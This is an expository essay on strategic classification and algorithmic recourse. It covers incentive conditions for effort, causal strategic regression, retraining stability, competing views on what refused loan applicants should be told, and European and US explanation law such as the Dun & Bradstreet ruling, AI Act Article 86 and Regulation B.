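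Sometimes no weights will work. If an hour of studying added only 1 mark to each piece, a student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and would have 20 minutes to spare. Write $s_T$ and $s_W$ for the marks that an hour of studying adds to the test and the homework, and $c_T$ and $c_W$ for the marks that an hour of cheating or copying adds. The teacher can get students to spend all their time studying exactly when

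$$\frac{s_T}{c_T} + \frac{s_W}{c_W} \ge 1.$$

The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan extended this to any number of activities and features. They proved that if some rule that never penalizes higher feature values can induce a given pattern of effort, then a weighted sum of the features can too. They also gave an efficient method for finding the weights.

An employer can apply the condition to commits. A tool that produces thousands of commits in a minute makes their fraction practically zero, so commits can't help keep applicants studying. If the employer added a supervised coding test, the test's fraction would have to be at least 1 on its own, meaning that learning to program raises the score at least as fast as memorising answers does. Even then, the employer could give commits only a tiny weight.

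The teacher in this model knows how much each activity raises a grade, and all students are alike. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) drop some of these simplifications in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*. People in their model want to pass a yes-or-no test with reasonably high probability, which is more like applying for a loan than trying for the highest possible grade. They may also misunderstand the rule or how their features influence one another. This matters for minimal-change advice, because an applicant who receives only a letter knows one record that would be accepted and has to guess the rest of the rule.

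### When accuracy, improvement and the true causes conflict

Even rewarding a true cause can leave people worse off. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) illustrates this with a car insurer that can see three facts about each customer but not how defensively they drive. In the example, defensive driving and knowing how to ride a motorcycle each reduce accidents by one unit.

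| What the insurer rewards | How customers respond | Change in safety | How well the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | Buy a new car, then drive more defensively to protect it | +2 | Badly for customers who already owned a car |
| Driving a minivan | Buy a minivan | 0 | Well for customers who don't respond, since minivan drivers are often careful parents |
| Having a motorcycle licence | Learn to ride, then take more risks in the car as well | +1 − 2 = −1 | Badly once customers respond |

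Of these three facts, only the licence directly reduces accidents. An insurer that based its rule on true causes would reward it, but its customers would have more accidents. Rewarding car ownership makes people safer, although owning a car doesn't prevent accidents by itself. Owning a minivan helps the insurer predict accidents only while few people buy one for the discount.

The three aims stop conflicting if the insurer can record everything that influences accidents. The true weights then give the best predictions, encourage the most improvement and describe the causes correctly. A lender or an employer can never record every relevant factor, so it has to decide which aim matters most.

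An insurer that cares most about safety can test different rules, so it doesn't have to know the causes in advance. Shavit and colleagues' method first measures average safety with no rewards, then rewards one feature at a time and measures the change. In the example, the three trials would give +2, 0 and −1, and the final weights should be in the same proportions. The insurer should reward car ownership, ignore minivans and charge people with motorcycle licences more, even though the licence is the only recorded feature that itself makes people safer. The trials can run at the same time on different groups of customers, with one group for each feature and one with no rewards.

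This avoids Miller and colleagues' obstacle, which applies only to people who have to work from records, but it requires the insurer to experiment on its customers. In the third trial, the insurer pays some of them to become more reckless and finds this out from their accidents. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that predictions get worse during the trials, and that the method suits outcomes that arrive quickly, such as short-term repayment, better than long-term professional success.

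It also needs a score that rises smoothly, like an insurance premium. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that such a score makes it possible to work out people's original records from their changed ones. A yes-or-no rule doesn't allow that, because applicants who make the smallest change all end up on the boundary. A bank that sees an income of exactly £45,000 can't tell whether it was £30,000 or £44,000 before. The paper concentrates on keeping yes-or-no decisions accurate when some responses change the target, a question most causal work had passed over in favour of improvement.

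### Choosing the rule and the advice together

In most of this research, people can see the whole rule. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez instead studied a lender that reveals only the records it recommends and can choose its rule and recommendations together. One of their examples shows that offering more ways to qualify can reduce improvement. Suppose 10% of applicants have a record A and always repay, 80% have B and repay half the time, and 10% have C and repay 40% of the time. The lender benefits from lending to anyone with more than a 10% chance of repaying, and every applicant can reach A.

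If the lender approves and recommends only A, everyone moves there and repays, and the lender gains 0.9 per applicant. If it promises to approve B as well, the 80% of applicants with that record stay there, and the gain falls to 0.5. Approving only A is therefore better for the lender, provided that reaching A makes people as reliable as those who started there. If they only learn to look like A, everyone is approved but repays at their old rates, and the lender gains 0.44 per applicant. It would have gained the same by approving everyone as they were, so the applicants' effort is wasted.

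A lender that chooses its rule this way also has to know what happens when it retrains. An invented example with one feature shows the main effect. Suppose the feature averages 0 across applicants with a standard deviation of 1, and the target equals the feature, so the correct weight is 1. The lender multiplies the feature by a weight $w$ to predict the target. Applicants respond by raising the feature by $w$, since a larger weight gives them more reason to raise it.

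If the target doesn't move, the next model's weight is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x+w)\,x]}{\mathbb{E}[(x+w)^2]} = \frac{1}{1+w^2}.$$

With repeated retraining, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.68. The bank ends up relying less on the feature than it would if nobody had gamed it. If the target instead rises by the same amount as the feature, the two remain equal, and every retraining gives a weight of 1.

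The weight falls in the first case only because the bank's formula has no constant term. If it had one, the bank could subtract the same amount from everybody's prediction and go back to a weight of 1. Its predictions would be as good as before, but applicants would keep gaming, and anyone who refused would fall behind. Gaming makes predictions permanently worse when some people find it easier than others, because no single correction fits everyone.

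Avasarala and colleagues work out the general version, with many features that influence one another and a target that may respond to some of them. In their model the institution recommends the action that gives each person the best balance between a higher score and the cost of acting. If costs rise with the square of the effort, the answer is a formula:

$$a^* = \frac{\kappa}{2}\, C^{-1} G_x w$$

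Here $w$ holds the model's weights, $C$ measures how hard each feature is to change, $G_x$ describes how a change in one feature affects the others, and $\kappa$ sets how readily people act. A person therefore gains most by working on features that are easy to change and that raise the score a lot, either directly or through their effects on other features. With one feature and a suitable $C$, this is the shift by $w$ in the example.

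The person's own record doesn't appear in the formula, so everyone gets the same advice. A minimal-change explanation instead tells each refused person how far they are from a yes. Avasarala and colleagues can leave the record out because their model gives a score without a cut-off.

When everyone has followed the advice, the features have moved by $Aw$ and the target by $Bw$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ follow from the costs and the causal graph. The institution fits new weights to these shifted data, the advice changes, and the process repeats. The aim is a performatively stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged. Avasarala and colleagues prove that full retraining gets there if

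$$\kappa < \frac{\gamma}{\beta\,\Lambda},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the same measures of the error function's curvature as in Perdomo and colleagues' condition. The number $\Lambda$ combines how cheap actions are with how far their effects spread.

With the constants that the researchers estimated from their data, this guarantee covers only values of $\kappa$ below about one hundred-millionth. Yet on data about credit card customers in Taiwan, retraining settled within a few rounds for every value they tried, up to 15. On a simulated population of loan applicants, it settled for the smaller values but failed at 5, 10 and 15. They attribute the gap between the guarantee and the experiments to the proof, which has to allow for the worst case everywhere. A bank therefore can't use the condition to tell whether its own retraining will settle.

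Some of the failures may also arise because Avasarala and colleagues define the rule as a weighted sum without a constant term. Their advice moves everyone by the same amount, so with squared error as the measure, a constant term would absorb the whole shift and the weights would not change.

The Taiwanese data cover 30,000 customers. The researchers condensed the 23 variables into six, drew the causal graph themselves, and estimated the strength of its links by regression. An ordinary model, trained as if nobody would respond to it, made larger errors than the stable model once people had acted, and the difference grew as people acted more readily. The stable model was close to the best one that a long random search could find.

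These results are weak evidence about repayment or gaming. The target was a probability that a logistic regression had calculated from the same six features, not whether customers repaid, so any feature that a customer changed had helped produce the target. In the simulated loans, too, every feature that applicants could change influenced the target, directly or through another feature. Neither test included anything like the dummy credit cards in Avasarala and colleagues' example of gaming, which would raise a score without changing the target. In the main set of costs for the Taiwanese data, the easiest feature for a customer to change was the credit limit, which the bank sets.

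Avasarala and colleagues mention *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, a 2026 paper by Gois and colleagues, among work that takes account of how features influence one another. Avasarala and colleagues' own method needs someone to supply the causal graph, and they say the next step is to learn the graph while the advice is in use. Shavit and colleagues' trials suggest one way to do this, though it would give some applicants advice that turns out to be bad.

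## What should a refused person be told?

A bank that has settled on a rule still has to decide what to tell the people it refuses, and it can usually choose among many true statements. Our first applicant, with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000, would have got her loan with an income of £45,000, with debts of £2,500, or with smaller changes to both. If the model had also used her age or postcode, the bank could have made true statements about those too. Researchers disagree about which to send her. Some think the bank's first aim should be to help her get a different decision next time, and others think it should be to help her understand why she was refused.

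### The case for putting action first

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that recourse matters because people make long plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone borrows to buy a car, needs the car to reach a better-paid job, and needs the job to support a family, so a refused loan disrupts every later step. They cite a study of people whose driving licences New Jersey had suspended, in which 42% reported losing their jobs and 45% of those who lost their jobs could not find another.

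Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, a good that would keep providing a benefit if circumstances changed. Friendship is an example, because a friend would still take your side if things went badly. Someone who has recourse can likewise get one bad decision reversed and knows that she could reverse others, so she can plan without constant worry. They also give a Kantian argument that respecting people's dignity means respecting their capacity to choose goals and direct their own lives. People can't do that if they don't know what it would take to get a different answer.

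If recourse matters because people build plans on it, advice that fails can be worse than none. A person who hears nothing may try another lender, while someone given advice may spend two years following it after it has stopped working. Upadhyay and colleagues found that the smallest change often stops working when the lender updates its model. People's need to plan is therefore a reason to give them reliable recourse, but not to send them the smallest change as it stands.

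Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest two ways to protect people when the model changes, both borrowed from criminal law. An institution could honour its advice, either for ever or until a stated date, as US courts don't apply a new law retroactively to the disadvantage of an accused person. Or it could follow the European principle that the milder of the old and new rules applies. Under that principle, if the bank raises its cut-off from 25 to 30 while our applicant is working towards £45,000, she still gets her loan at £45,000. If the bank instead lowers the cut-off to 20, she gets it at £40,000. A bank with plenty to lend could keep this promise, but a university with a limited number of places could do so only by refusing somebody else or adding places.

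They also consider the objection that recourse distracts from the insecurity that makes people need it, and puts one more burden on those with the least time and money. They reply that recourse already exists but is unfairly distributed. Wealthy people pay lawyers to get parking tickets cancelled, and powerful parents get their children into prestigious universities through private contacts. That is a good reason to spread recourse more widely, but a refused person who gets advice may still seem to be at fault if she doesn't follow it.

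### The case for putting understanding first

*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) centers on that worry. Its example is a 65-year-old whom a bank's model refuses a loan. The model would have approved her if she had been five to ten years younger, or if she had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. Age counted most in the decision, and the change in age was the smaller of the two.

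The statement about age is useless as advice, but she needs it to contest the decision. She learns from it that the bank marked her down for being close to retirement, and she can ask a regulator or a court whether that was lawful. The bank may have a good answer, but she can't ask for it if she doesn't know her age counted against her. The statement about debt and income gives her something she can work on, but it would lead her to believe that her finances were the main problem.

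Age, the feature the bank left out, could also make the advice fail, because she will get older while she pays off the debt. Her shortfall equals the penalty for five to ten years of age, so if that penalty rises steadily, each year adds between a tenth and a fifth of the original shortfall. If she needs five years to make the changes, the shortfall will have grown to one and a half to two times its original size, and the model will refuse her again.

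A search limited to changeable features can still turn up absurd reasons. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention a real tool for screening job applicants that favoured people named Jared. An applicant can legally change his name, so he could follow advice to do so. But the link between the name and the job is spurious, and an applicant who knew about it would have strong grounds for complaint.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also argue that advice can shift responsibility. In their example, a fire spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials that broke the safety rules. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had installed fountains along the walls instead of keeping books and furniture there. This would be unacceptable as an explanation because it omits what the developer did wrong. Advice to a refused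 borrower similarly presupposes that the model is sound.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that understanding a decision requires a grasp of the main factors behind it, so a true statement about what would have changed the decision isn't enough. But they don't offer a method for finding the main factors, and they accept that minimal-change explanations may be the wrong tool for it. Closeness to the decision boundary can't show which factors are the main ones, since it depends on the measure of distance. They suggest looking for features that matter consistently across many people, but a feature that rarely matters to others could still have decided a particular person's case.

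Their claim that such explanations would expose bias, even through proxies, also seems too optimistic. If a model penalizes a postcode where mostly Black families live, an accurate explanation will name the postcode, but the applicant would still need data about many other people to show that the bank was in effect penalizing race. Explanations of individual decisions can prompt an investigation, but they can't replace an audit of the model.

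### Sending both

The two positions differ more in principle than in practice. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't object to advice as long as the institution calls it a recommendation and always sends an explanation of the main reasons with it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish an appeal, which corrects a decision based on faulty data, from recourse in the narrow sense, and they want institutions to offer both. If a bank can send only the reasons or only the advice, it should send the reasons, because a refused person can look for advice elsewhere but can't learn from advice alone what the bank left out.

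Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draft a letter listing the changes that would have led to approval. If the refused person believes her record should already show those changes, she can appeal to a named authority. Otherwise, she has until a given date to make them. The letter helps her spot errors in the features it mentions, but not in the others. Enclosing a copy of her record would let her check those too.

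For some people, even the easiest route is too hard to recommend, as with a would-be pilot with poor eyesight who could qualify only after risky surgery. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would still tell him about the route, but with a warning that it may not be worth pursuing, because presenting it as ordinary advice would suggest that he is to blame if he doesn't take it. They would also have institutions count these cases, since a large number would suggest a problem with the system itself. Kothari and colleagues' method can supply part of that count by finding the people who have no route at all.

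The person who receives the letter may also be unable to act on it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer has classed a treatment as "non-routine" and so won't pay for it. They want relatives or appointed representatives to be able to appeal or seek recourse for such people, whereas the usual calculation considers only what the person can do herself.

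### Who chooses among the true statements?

Barocas and colleagues find a paradox in advice meant to respect people's autonomy. To advise an applicant well, the bank has to judge what would be good for her. It could judge better if it knew about her health, family and plans to study, but collecting those facts would invade her privacy, which is part of her autonomy too. If lenders looked at social media, people might hide or change their friendships to protect their credit.

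Even ordinary advice can imply a judgment about how to live. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give the example of advice to cut "non-essential" spending, which might include a person's church donations or family gatherings. Budde and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking people what they can't change, without requiring them to say why.

People also give lawyers private information and let them make decisions, and few would call that a loss of autonomy. But the law requires a lawyer to act in the client's interest and places no such duty on a lender. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty, known as a fiduciary duty, for institutions that explain their decisions.

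Without one, the institution can choose explanations that serve its own interests. Suppose our bank charges 15% interest to people who score 25 and 8% to people who score 32. It can truthfully tell the applicant that an income of £45,000 would get her a loan, without mentioning that £52,000 would get her one at 8%. The smaller target looks kinder and may earn the bank more.

Giving people several explanations, or a tool that lets them try out changes, would reduce the bank's power to choose for them. But Barocas and colleagues warn that this could let someone reconstruct the model, so firms worried about gaming or trade secrets are unlikely to offer it. Two exact explanations revealed our bank's simple rule, and 30 suitably different ones would reveal a linear model with 30 features. A list of the main reasons reveals much less because it contains no exact values, so secrecy is a weaker excuse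 for withholding it than for withholding precise advice.

### How an institution can mislead with true statements

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare choosing among explanations to p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report the ones with statistically significant results. A single decision by a complex model may have thousands of true minimal-change explanations. A company can search them for one that hides bias, or give an applicant and a regulator different ones. Checking each explanation separately would not expose the problem, because each would be true.

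Their remedy is for institutions to "pre-register" how they generate explanations and what assumptions they make, and then keep to that method even when people dislike the results. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require institutions to at least disclose the method. Either rule would help an auditor more than an applicant, who sees only her own letter.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also cite a 2021 paper by Slack and colleagues, *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, about a problem that disclosing the method would not solve. Many search methods start from the person's record and follow the slope of the model's score, so a slight difference in the record can lead to a very different answer. Slack and colleagues trained models to exploit this. On the original records, the search recommended changes that looked about equally demanding for different groups. When the records of people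 in one group were slightly altered, it found much easier changes for that group. An auditor who tested only the unaltered records would think the model fair.

### What European law requires

An institution can also refuse to explain. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her uncreditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret.

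The company lost in October 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and this information suggested that her credit was very good. It told her nothing more after losing, but the city authority that had to enforce the decision ruled that the company had done enough. CK then went to court herself, and the Austrian court asked the European court what the law required. The European court answered in February 2025.

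The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When a company makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, that person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. The right exists mainly to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and, according to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, how it was used.

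The judges then say the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a minimal-change explanation, but the ruling doesn't mention the smallest change or one that she could make. The right exists mainly to help people contest decisions, and an explanation that covered only features they can change would probably serve that purpose badly. If our bank wrote only about income, the applicant wouldn't learn that it had also used her debts. She could use a separate GDPR right to see her data and check whether the bank had recorded those debts correctly.

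The ruling also limits the use of secrecy as an excuse. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't make denying access the general rule whenever a trade secret is involved, as an Austrian provision did. This partly resolves the conflict that Barocas and colleagues describe, since a judge can see the details without the applicant or a competitor seeing them. The judge could also notice that an explanation doesn't match the model, but only if someone has complained.

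The EU's AI Act adds a right for people whose cases fall outside the GDPR rule because a human made the final decision. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk AI system can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The act's high-risk uses include judging creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding admissions. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

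It is less clear when people can use this right. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date from which the act applies. The European Union amended the act in 2026 but left Article 86 and its date unchanged, so on the text alone the right already exists. However, the amendments postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which of these uses are high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that the right has nothing to apply to until then.

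Another provision may delay it further. The act covers high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that kept using the same model could claim that it owed its applicants no explanation under Article 86. If it only retrained the model on new borrowers, there could be a dispute over whether the design had changed significantly.

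### What US law requires

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Regulation B, which implements a law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender that refuses someone credit to state the specific reasons. Barocas and colleagues quote the central requirement as it stood in 2019: "The creditor must disclose the actual reasons for denial". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the 65-year-old's age was the main reason for her refusal, a US lender could not lawfully tell her only about her debts. This requirement is consistent with the view that understanding should come first.

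The reasons can still be uninformative. According to the official interpretation of the regulation, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

The interpretation suggests two ways to find the principal reasons, and they can give different answers. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with that of all applicants. Suppose people who just pass at our bank average £37,000 in income and £6,000 in debt. Our applicant is seven points behind them on income and eight on debt, so debt comes first. If all applicants average £42,000 in income and £7,000 in debt, she is 12 points behind on income and six on debt, so income comes first. Neither comparison shows how large a change she would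 need.

A lender must give reasons even when its model is complicated. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for the regulation, said so in guidance published in 2022. The duty comes from the regulation, so it would remain if the bureau withdrew that guidance.

None of these laws requires that following the advice lead to acceptance. A US lender can comply by listing accurate reasons even if changing any one of the listed features wouldn't get the applicant accepted, as Cheon and colleagues found for many of the lists they tested. The European court's suggestion about different data also applies to data that people can't change, and it doesn't oblige the company to decide the same way next year. Article 86 concerns a decision already made. Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a minimal-change explanation as a promise, so that anyone who followed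 it would at least be accepted, but none of the three laws does this.

Laws that require an explanation also don't require that the advice lead to improvement. An employer could accurately tell an applicant that she had too few code commits, and she could get an interview next time by installing a tool that makes them automatically. The employer would have met its legal duty even though she would be no better at programming.
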